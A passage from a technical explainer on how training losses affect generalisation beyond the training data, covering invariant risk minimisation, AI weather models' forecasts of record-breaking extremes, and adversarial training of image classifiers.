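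In the original experiment, accuracy in the test environment was 17.1% for a network trained on the average loss, 66.9% for one trained with IRM, and 73.0% for one given the digits in grey. IRM therefore removed most of the dependence on colour, even though the training method did not specify colour as the misleading cue.

### When the invariance penalty fails

IRM's success with coloured digits has been hard to extend. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried IRM on a version with two colours for each label, using two different ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than training on the average loss with either division, although a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the reliable cue and digit shape the unreliable one, and the practical IRM penalty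 failed more visibly than it had in the original task.

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski explained part of the difficulty in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They found that, for linear models, IRM can learn the right classifier if there are more training environments than independent misleading features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses misleading features can satisfy the invariance condition and have a lower training loss than the right one, so IRM selects it.

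A result in Arjovsky and colleagues' own paper suggests why. Each environment adds one equation that a linear invariant classifier must satisfy. Two equations are enough to rule out a single misleading colour, but they leave many solutions if a photograph's background has dozens of independent features.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a nonlinear classifier can come very close to satisfying the penalty in training and still rely on misleading cues, as an ordinary classifier does, in an environment that differs enough from the training environments. The penalty, like the rest of the training objective, is computed only on training inputs.

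IRM also requires someone to divide the data into environments, which is awkward when conditions change gradually. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which the data were collected. A detector goes through the network's internal features in that order and bets that the data are changing. If the lighting or table colour changes as a robot gathers its training examples, and the features reveal this, the detector's winnings grow. The training objective adds these winnings as a penalty, so the network learns features that hide the change. Majumdar reports that this helps in numerical experiments and with a simulated robot. The penalty can only remove cues that changed during data collection, so it would not remove table colour as a cue if the table was always the same colour.

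### Do these losses beat the plain average?

Two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, later ran a large comparison whose results were unfavorable to IRM. They argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that earlier studies had compared methods under inconsistent conditions, and they built a shared test called DomainBed. It uses seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on all but one environment and is tested on the one left out.

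They paid particular attention to how developers choose settings such as λ, since the right answers for the new environment aren't normally available. DomainBed includes three rules:

- Choose the settings that work best on held-back images from the training environments.
- Leave out each training environment in turn, and choose the settings that work best on the missing one.
- Choose the settings that work best on images from the test environment itself, which a developer usually couldn't do.

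Under the first rule, the average loss gave 66.6% accuracy over the seven collections. IRM gave 65.4% and group DRO, with environments as the groups, gave 64.8%. The best of the 13 alternatives, CORAL, reached only 67.5%. It makes the statistics of the network's features similar across environments.

On the coloured digits, scores depended heavily on the selection rule. Averaged over the three possible test environments, IRM scored 52.0% and the average loss 51.5% under the first rule. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test environment, IRM scored 67.7% and the average loss 57.8%. This is expected. If colour is right 85% of the time on the held-back images and shape only 75%, choosing by accuracy on those images favours settings that make the network use colour, which leaves little benefit from a loss designed to ignore it.

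Later work has mostly agreed that the average loss is hard to beat. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Haoran Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on data from several hospitals. They found no significant gain over the average loss on real medical images, even though such images can contain the kind of misleading cues these methods are meant to handle. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Yu, Li and colleagues write in *ODP-Bench* (2025) that the field still has no algorithm that significantly improves on the average loss, citing DomainBed among their evidence.

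This is consistent with gains of 25 points or more on Waterbirds because the two tests differ. Waterbirds provides labels for the misleading cue, examples of every group, and a balanced validation set, while DomainBed provides only the names of the environments and tests models in a new one.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues offer another explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). They argue that in most popular benchmarks, the cue doesn't become misleading enough in the test environment to show the benefit of ignoring it. Their evidence is that on most of them, models that do better in the training environments also do better in the new one. The coloured digits have the opposite pattern, since the colour classifier is better in training (85% against 75%) and much worse in the test (10% against 75%). When accuracy rises together in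 both environments, using every available cue doesn't hurt a model, so the average loss should perform best.

This is a good reason not to treat DomainBed as proof that invariance losses are useless, but it doesn't show that they work. If the benchmarks resemble the shifts that models usually encounter, cues that reverse may be uncommon in practice, and the average loss would often be the sensible choice. The special losses would then be worth using mainly where developers have a specific reason to expect a reversal, as with the X-ray tokens.

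Developers may also be unable to tell which situation they are in. Yu and colleagues used 1,444 models and 29 test sets to test ten methods for estimating a model's accuracy on new data without the right answers. The methods did well when the new images were artificially corrupted versions of familiar ones, but generally failed on natural changes such as a new camera location or a different population of patients.

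## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Researchers can use record-breaking weather to test whether a better loss helps a model beyond its training data. For example, a town may have a July day hotter than any July day there in the model's forty years of training data. Several teams have changed a weather model's loss and measured the effect on its forecasts of extreme heat, wind or rain.

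Neural networks now compete with the physics-based programs that weather services run. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then repeats this with its own predictions as input to produce a ten-day forecast. Google DeepMind trained it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather since 1979 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One version produces about 86 million numbers at each step, and its training loss is their squared error, with more weight on some variables.

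### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm has an equal chance of hitting a town with winds of 40 metres per second or missing it and leaving winds of 10. A forecast of 25, the mean, minimises expected squared error, even though that wind speed will not occur. Its expected squared error is 225, compared with 450 for a forecast of 40 or 10. Under absolute error, every forecast from 10 to 40 is equally good, with an expected error of 15.

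The same preference removes storms from forecast maps. If a forecast puts a storm of the right strength in slightly the wrong place, it has one error where the storm occurs and another where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. For example, suppose a small storm will raise the wind by 10 in one of five neighbouring grid cells, but the model can't predict which one.

| Forecast | Expected total squared error |
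|---|---|
| Full-strength storm in one of the five cells | 160 |
| No storm | 100 |
| A rise of 2 in all five cells | 80 |

The realistic forecast has the worst score, and the best one shows a slight breeze over the whole area.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much blurring is best. Scale the real weather so that its standard deviation is 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast and ρ the correlation between forecast and outcome. The expected squared error is then

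σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast has only 60% of the natural variation. Its error is 0.64, compared with 0.80 for a forecast with the full variation.

This calculation applies separately to each size of weather pattern. Small patterns are harder to predict than large ones, especially several days ahead, so training on squared error smooths them most. Subich and colleagues tracked patterns about 400 km long while a coarser version of GraphCast was training. After a brief initial adjustment, the strength of these patterns in the forecasts closely followed how well the model could predict them.

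### Changing only GraphCast's loss

The squared error can be split into two parts:

(σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ).

The first part penalizes having too much or too little variation, and the second penalizes putting features in the wrong place. But the second part is multiplied by σ, so a model can reduce it by making every feature weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced that σ with σ² or 1, whichever is larger, and applied the new formula at each scale. The loss is then lowest at σ = 1 for any correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, the loss is 0.80 for a full-strength forecast and 0.96 for one at 60% strength.

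They fine-tuned a public version of GraphCast with this loss on weather from 2016 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. They measured effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features a forecast shows realistically. The original model's effective resolution was about 1,250 km in five-day forecasts, while the fine-tuned model reached about 160 km in long forecasts.

The two figures reflect different limits. At 1,250 km, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy of the weather patterns. The new model never loses that much in the same way, so Subich and colleagues used the scale at which it starts to show too much small-scale variation. The improvement is large, but the ratio of the two figures is not an exact measure of it.

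To check whether the loss was responsible, they repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. Both models still blurred small features, although absolute error made medium-sized ones somewhat sharper. This comparison is unusually good evidence about the effect of a loss function because the starting model, data and training schedule were the same.

The new loss also improved forecasts of storm strength. Five days ahead, both the original and the new model placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Over the summer of 2022, the new model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the ECMWF data used to train it, and their positions were no less accurate than the original model's. The new model's rain forecasts were worse than the original's for the first few days ahead, probably because a loss based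 on smooth waves doesn't suit rain, which is patchy and never negative.

The new loss made little difference to extreme temperatures near the ground. The original GraphCast already produced a realistic range of them, perhaps because local elevation strongly affects temperature and the model always receives elevation as an input. So if the model underestimates record heat, blurring may not be the main reason. Subich and colleagues say they have not shown that the new loss helps out of distribution, for example in a future climate.

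### Forecasting a local record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on weather more extreme than their training data. They compared the results with those from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, which calculates forecasts from equations for the atmosphere.

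The land outside Antarctica was divided into 244,450 grid cells. A 2020 value counted as a record if it was above the highest temperature, below the lowest temperature or above the strongest wind in ERA5 for the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells and at several times of day.

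Across all the weather of 2020, all three AI models had lower wind errors than HRES at nearly all forecast lengths, and all but Pangu-Weather had lower temperature errors at most lengths. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

The AI models underestimated record heat and wind and predicted temperatures that were too high during record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but only slightly. The 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, had described HRES's error for heat records as nearly constant.

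Part of this pattern could arise without any failure to extrapolate. In the example of the storm that may hit a town, a forecast of 25 is right on average, but it is 15 too low on every day when the storm hits. A test that includes only those days makes the forecast look biased. If the weather follows a normal distribution, the forecast with the lowest squared error falls short of an extreme by

(1 − ρ²) × the distance of the outcome from average.

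This shortfall also grows linearly with distance from average, and is about 10% of that distance when the correlation is 0.95. A forecast with the same correlation but realistic variation falls short by only 1 − ρ, or 5%, so evaluating forecasts on days chosen by their outcome favours a model that doesn't blur.

Zhang and colleagues recognized this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, and ran another test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES was still more accurate, although there were far fewer cases. Its advantage was also greatest for short forecasts, where the weather is most predictable and squared error should cause the least blurring. Both results suggest that the AI models do have trouble extrapolating.

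A local record may still fall within the range of a model's training data. A temperature that is new for Siberia in May may be ordinary in Spain, and a network that treats the two places similarly could learn from the Spanish examples. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts had trained on weather through 2019, so its training data may have included some of the "unprecedented" values. That should have helped GraphCast, but HRES still did better.

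### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the record, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* To control the model's training data, they trained NVIDIA's FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of ERA5, with five random seeds for each.

Sun and colleagues trained one version without the quarter of the data in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly every moment with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

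The models whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. In forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, these models did even worse, predicting that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

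Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths. Their training data did include equally low pressures outside the tropics, but those came from a different kind of storm, in which low pressure and strong wind are less closely linked.

Sun and colleagues also trained models without strong cyclones from one basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The models still forecast intensification in that basin, and for many storms the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hectopascals. They generally did worse than models trained on all the data, but did about equally well for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms. The network had transferred what it learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another, even though its input contains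 clues to location.

The architecture and loss were the same in all the experiments, so the differences came from the training data. Sun and colleagues say that a weighted loss can help a model learn rare events in its training set but won't help with gray swans, which are absent from it. Even a weight of 1,000 on Category 5 cyclones doesn't change the loss if the training data contains none.

### Giving extremes more weight

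Most losses designed for extreme weather address events that are rare in the training data rather than missing from it. *ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Exloss, a modified squared error that penalizes underestimating an extreme more than overestimating it. In the storm example, weighting underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates raises the best forecast from 25 to 34.

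The full ExtremeCast system also has a diffusion model, which adds fine detail to the forecast, and ExBooster, a step that requires no training. ExBooster makes 50 noisy copies of a forecast and uses them to widen its range of values. Xu and colleagues tested different combinations of these components on forecasts five days ahead. The table shows how well each combination identified the highest 0.5% of temperatures and wind speeds at each location, with 1 being a perfect score.

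| System | Temperature | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Exloss | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Exloss and ExBooster | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion model and ExBooster | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Exloss clearly helped the basic model, but it added much less to a system that already had the other two parts. For wind, adding ExBooster after training helped almost as much as changing the loss.

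These extremes are far more common than the records in Zhang and colleagues' test. The training set has four values a day for 39 years, or about 4,700 for each location and calendar month, and the highest 0.5% would include about 23 of them. A model trained with Exloss can therefore learn from real examples of such extremes, but these results don't show whether Exloss would help with values higher than any in the training set.

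*Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes HRRRCast, a regional model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and its partners that forecasts rain and storms over the contiguous United States. Its loss function uses a milder version of the same idea, giving ordinary values a weight of 1 and gradually raising the weight to 3 for the most intense rain and radar echoes. All other variables keep ordinary squared error.

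In tests on a coarser version of the model, weighting consistently improved forecasts of where heavy rain and strong radar echoes would occur, especially after the first few hours. A maximum weight of 3 generally worked best for radar echoes, while 3 and 5 gave very similar results for rain. Carpenter and colleagues chose 3 because stronger weighting could make the overall range of forecasts less realistic. Some short-range rain models use weights of up to 800.

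Importance weights can lose their effect when a classifier fits every training example, but a weather model is unlikely to fit its data that closely. The weather six hours ahead is never fully predictable from the inputs, so some error remains and the weights still determine which errors count most. This may be why moderate weights work here. The tests used thresholds such as 11.5 mm of rain in an hour, which is heavy but well within the range of nine years of American weather.

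### Scoring the whole distribution

Instead of shifting a single forecast upwards, developers can train a model to forecast several possible outcomes. The usual loss is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define it as

the integral over all z of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})²,

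where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will the wind be at most z?", added up over every possible z.

For the storm that may hit the town, the correct forecast gives speeds of 10 and 40 a 50% chance each. Between those speeds, F is 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.25 whichever speed occurs, and over the range of 30 this gives a CRPS of 7.5. A forecast of exactly 25 has a CRPS of 15, because the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error. A model trained to minimize CRPS therefore does best by forecasting both possible speeds instead of their average.

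A model that produces random samples can learn from an equivalent formula:

average distance from a sample to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two samples.

The first term rewards samples close to the outcome, and the second keeps the samples from all taking the same value. Developers usually apply these terms to each variable and location separately.

CRPS is a proper scoring rule, but that doesn't make forecasts of extremes reliable. Wessel and colleagues point out that real models can't represent the true probabilities exactly and are trained on limited data. The errors a model makes therefore depend on which proper score is used to train it. Rare events also contribute little to the average score.

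They therefore added a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score. Forecasts are tail-calibrated above a threshold, say 20 metres per second, if two conditions hold. Their average probability of exceeding the threshold must match how often the wind exceeds it, and the wind speeds above the threshold must follow the distribution that the forecasts gave for that range.

Wessel and colleagues tested this on UK wind speeds, using models that correct existing weather forecasts. The models ranged from simple formulas to neural networks that generate samples. With ordinary training, none of them, including the more flexible ones, was well calibrated for extreme winds. The penalty made forecasts more reliable for extreme winds but less reliable for ordinary winds. It also depends on having outcomes above the threshold. If many winds in the training data exceed 20, they can be used to check forecasts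 above 20, but the data contain no winds that can be used to check forecasts above the record.

### Better tracks, weak winds

AI models that forecast a range of outcomes have improved quickly since Zhang and colleagues' comparison. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN is trained with CRPS, its older GenCast is a diffusion model, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 applies CRPS to both the weather map and the map's wave patterns. The paper compared them with IFS-ENS, for which ECMWF runs its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

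Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN and GenCast with IFS-ENS on 41 storms from 2025 that all three systems had tracked well enough to score. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than IFS-ENS did for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN was also better at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

Both AI models underestimated peak winds by similar amounts in forecasts of up to several days, while the average bias of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. Scoring the whole distribution did not remove the weakness that Subich and colleagues traced to squared error in GraphCast.

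Some of the bias may come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Developers trained FGN and GenCast on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on newer ECMWF data with stronger winds, but the models' wind speeds remained closer to ERA5's. Even with a perfect loss function, a model would learn to predict winds that are too weak if the winds in its training data are too weak.

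In an earlier comparison on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast's CRPS around cyclones was 3–5% better than FourCastNet 3's for much of the forecast, even though FourCastNet 3 was trained on CRPS. However, FourCastNet 3 had the smaller bias in peak winds for about the first six days.

These results are weak evidence of which loss is better, because the models differ in many other ways. GenCast has about 57 million parameters, FourCastNet 3 has 711 million, and FGN combines four networks of 180 million each. The models also differ in architecture, training effort and the length of each forecast step, and the 2025 versions had extra training data.

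Carpenter and colleagues trained a model with CRPS and compared it with HRRRCast, whose forecasts come from a diffusion model. The CRPS model was better calibrated on most variables, but it was also hard to calibrate for rain and radar echoes, the variables with the most extreme values.

FGN also learned to pair strong winds with low pressure in cyclones, although its loss doesn't directly reward this. The loss, CRPS, scores wind and pressure separately. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure in FGN's cyclones was −0.83, compared with −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 in the reference data. The relationship may come from the architecture and training data.

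### Does the loss set the size of the bias?

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, argue that the loss and training data matter more than the architecture. They work at RWE Trading Americas, part of an energy company, and at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. For an event that exceeds the training maximum by δ, they predict an average error of about

−α × δ,

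where α depends on the loss and the data but not on the architecture, provided the network is large enough.

Garg and colleagues start from the idea that squared error makes a network predict averages. Near the edge of the training data, averaging pulls predictions towards common values, so the predicted curve rises less steeply than the true one. If both curves continue in straight lines, the gap between them grows in proportion to δ. This argument explains why underestimation is likely, but it doesn't prove their claim that it must happen. It assumes that the network's curve is too flat at the edge, and the training data alone don't determine how the curve continues.

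They measured α in ten AI models during two heatwaves and two cold spells. In five-day forecasts of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, Microsoft's Aurora had the highest α, about 0.28, and ECMWF's AIFS had almost none. In the cold spells, α ranged from about 0.34 to 0.56, with AIFS at about 0.44. FourCastNet 3, which was trained with CRPS, had the steepest slope in the 2021 Texas freeze.

AIFS used the same loss function for the heatwave and the freeze, so the loss alone can't explain such different biases. Garg and colleagues suggest that cold spells have more complicated causes and fewer good examples in ERA5. They also find that α depends more on how developers trained a model than on its type of architecture. But the comparison covers ten models that differ in several ways at once, so it is weak evidence about any one choice.

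The measurements also don't directly test the prediction. Garg and colleagues included places where the temperature was more than two standard deviations from normal for the time of year, whether or not it broke a record. Because they chose these places by the temperatures that occurred, even a good forecast of the average outcome would appear too mild there. Some of the slope could therefore come from ordinary uncertainty rather than a failure outside the training data.

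### Penalties for breaking physical laws

Physical laws hold in every climate, which makes them appealing to add to a loss. In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019), Tom Beucler and collaborators tried this with networks that imitated the part of a climate model that calculates the effects of clouds. Ordinary networks don't exactly conserve energy or mass, and small errors can build up over a long simulation. In one version, they trained the network on squared error plus a penalty for violating the conservation laws. In another, they built the laws into the network, so that its final layers always balanced the totals.

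Building conservation laws into the networks and penalising violations of them both helped the networks generalise to a warmer climate than the one used for training, but only building in the laws made the totals balance almost exactly. A penalty only adds to the loss when a law is violated, so training may still leave a small violation if it lowers the squared error enough.

Many wrong answers also satisfy conservation. Suppose clouds should add 7 units of heat to one layer of air and 3 to another. A network that predicts 3 and 7 conserves energy but heats each layer by the wrong amount. A conservation penalty still has an advantage over ordinary losses because it doesn't require the right answers. Developers could in principle apply it to invented inputs from a hotter climate to rule out some mistakes.

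Sun and colleagues' experiments with cyclones suggest that a physical penalty may not fix the main problem with gray swans. In a real cyclone, the force from the difference in pressure nearly balances the forces from the rotation of the storm and the Earth. FourCastNet failed to reproduce this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones. Yet the versions trained on strong cyclones forecast Category 5 storms much better than those that were not. Sun and colleagues conclude that missing examples were the primary cause of the poor forecasts, and that enforcing the balance might not improve them.

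In *Climate-invariant machine learning*, Beucler and collaborators later rewrote the inputs instead, so that their range changed less as the climate warmed. For example, they used relative humidity rather than total water vapour. Warm air can hold much more vapour, so the total may go far beyond its training range while relative humidity stays within its own. The networks then remained accurate across a wide range of climates. As with the network that received sin x instead of x, the improvement came from changing the inputs.

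### A loss that can reach beyond the data

In 2023, the statisticians Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method called engression and proved that its loss, which scores the whole predicted distribution, can help a model extrapolate. The network takes an input and random noise and produces samples of the outcome. Its loss is the sample formula for CRPS, extended to outcomes made up of several numbers.

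The proof depends on where the randomness enters. Suppose the outcome is

y = g(x + noise),

so that noise changes the input before the curve g acts on it. Let g be the square of its input, and let the noise be −2, 0 or 2 with equal chance. If the largest training input is 10, the outcomes there are 64, 100 and 144. The outcome 144 is g(12), so the training data contain information about the curve at 12 even though no input was above 10.

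A model trained with squared error fits only the average outcome at each input, which is about 102.7 at 10. With a loss on the whole distribution, the model has to reproduce 64, 100 and 144 as separate outcomes, so a model of this form has to learn g correctly up to 12.

The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The noise must enter before the curve is applied, and its distribution must not depend on the input. The curve must always rise or always fall, so that the largest outcome shows the effect of the largest noise. If the noise came after the curve, the outcomes at 10 might be 98, 100 and 102, which give no information about the curve's value at 12. Even when the assumptions hold, the data directly show the curve only as far beyond the largest input as the noise reaches.

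Weather fits these assumptions only partly. Errors in measuring the current state of the atmosphere enter before the physics acts on it, much like the noise in engression. But a forecast depends on millions of inputs, and raising one of them doesn't always push the outcome in the same direction. The measurement errors are also small compared with the difference between an ordinary cyclone and a Category 5 storm, so a model may learn little from them about storms stronger than any in the data.

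## Adversarial training: a loss over perturbed images

The most direct way to extend a loss beyond the training data is to create inputs that the data lack and train on them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but none of them after an attacker makes small changes.

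Small changes can do this because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a class score is the sum of all of them, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every value by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.92. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.017.

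### The worst image within reach

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on the most damaging change to each image. Their objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change of at most 8/255 per value. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and may alter all of them at once. This is called an L∞ limit, and it restricts only the largest single change.

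There are about 10^3,780 such images around each photograph, too many to check, so training has to search for one with a high loss. The search starts from a random allowed change. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value beyond the limit back within it. Mądry and colleagues repeated this seven times, with steps of 2 levels. They then updated the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, and repeated the process on the next batch with the new parameters.

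Adversarial training adds loss terms for images that are not in the training data, which importance weights and error penalties do not do. Group DRO also minimises a worst case, but over groups already in the data. Penalties on sample outliers do use invented images, but they train the model to have low confidence on them rather than to give a right answer. In adversarial training, the developer supplies the right answer by assuming that no allowed change alters what the picture shows.

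The search for perturbations also has to be good enough. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on networks trained with one large search step instead of several small ones. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the networks classified 61.58% of attacked photographs correctly. With a limit of 8/255, they classified 84.89% of ordinary photographs correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones. The written objective was the same in both cases, but at the larger limit the networks had learned to resist only the perturbations that the single step produced.

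### Progress on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' network got 87.3% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained normally. Its accuracy under attack was 56.1% when the attacker took one step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used, so developers can easily overestimate their own defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests every model on its leaderboard with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list classify fewer than 2% of images correctly under attack, although each gets at least 89% of ordinary photographs right. Mądry and colleagues' model classifies 44.04% correctly under the same attacks.

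The leaderboard's best model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It gets 93.68% of ordinary photographs and 73.71% of attacked ones right, so the gap has shrunk from 43 points to 20. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks another model first, with 75.28% under attack, but RobustBench lists that model at 73.10% under a stronger attack. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel surveyed for this limit is newer than 2024, which suggests that progress on the benchmark has slowed. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry gets 75.22% of ordinary photographs and 42.66% of attacked ones right.

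Much of the gain came from scale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic ones. They estimate that matching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's high-end chips, and that accuracy would level off near 90%. In their small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like the original class. The training objective assumes that a perturbed image still belongs to its original class. That assumption is false for these images, so a network that gives the original label is arguably making a mistake.

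### Learning the limit itself

A network can closely fit the set of changes it trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the reason in the network's first layer. Some of its units compute ReLU(α × (x − 0.3)), where x is a pixel and α is a positive constant. These units still output zero if an attacker raises a black background pixel to 0.3, but their output is positive for a pixel at 0.8.

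This defence fails against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. An L1 limit restricts the sum of the sizes of the changes, and an L2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of their squares, so both allow large changes to single pixels. Tramèr and Boneh's own digit network, trained with the 0.3 limit, got 91.1% right under the attack it had trained for. It got 12.1% right under an L1 attack and 11.3% under an L2 attack, while an undefended network got 12.4% and 8.5%. Attacks that follow the gradient had made the trained network look far safer, with 78.1% accuracy in the L2 case, because the units' output is flat below 0.3 and the gradient there doesn't show which pixels to change.

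On photographs, which have fewer pure black pixels, robustness carries over somewhat better to larger changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them at limits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. (The lead author is Daniel Kang, not the Katie Kang of the abstention experiments.) Their scores imply that a network trained with a limit of 1 averaged 28% accuracy over the six attacks. Its average over the five larger limits can't have been more than about 28%, because a larger limit also allows every smaller change. An undefended network averaged 4% over all six attacks, and taking the best adversarially trained network at each limit gives an average of 60%.

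### Other ways to change a photograph

Tramèr and Boneh also trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ limit of 4 levels, an L1 limit of 2,000 levels in total, or both. The L1 attacker could, for example, change eight brightness values by 250 levels each and leave the rest unchanged.

| Trained against | Ordinary photographs | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
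| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Training against the L1 attack carried over to the L∞ attack much better than the reverse. The network in the last row resisted both, but scored a few points lower on each than the network trained against that attack alone. It reached 100% accuracy on its training photographs, so much of its error came from failing to generalise to new photographs, even when they were changed in ways it had trained on.

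The L∞ network did even worse against rotations and shifts. When the attacker could rotate photographs by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels, it got about 9% right, barely above the undefended network's 5.9%. Moving a photograph by one pixel can change the values along every edge by far more than 4 levels, so the moved photograph is outside the L∞ limit even though people see the same picture. A network trained on rotations and shifts got about 83% right against them, but 0.0% against the L∞ attack. A network trained on both kinds of attack got 65.7% right when the attacker used the more damaging kind for each photograph. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, a mixture absent from training, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

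Networks can also be vulnerable to changes in colour. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which shifting hue and saturation, with brightness unchanged, cut networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some tasks no classifier can avoid the conflict between kinds of attack, however it is trained. As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose the label is plus or minus, and one strong measurement, +1 or −1, matches it 90% of the time. Ten thousand weak measurements each lean towards the label by an average of 0.02, with a noise standard deviation of 1. Their sum has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can reverse the lean of every weak measurement, and an L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong one.

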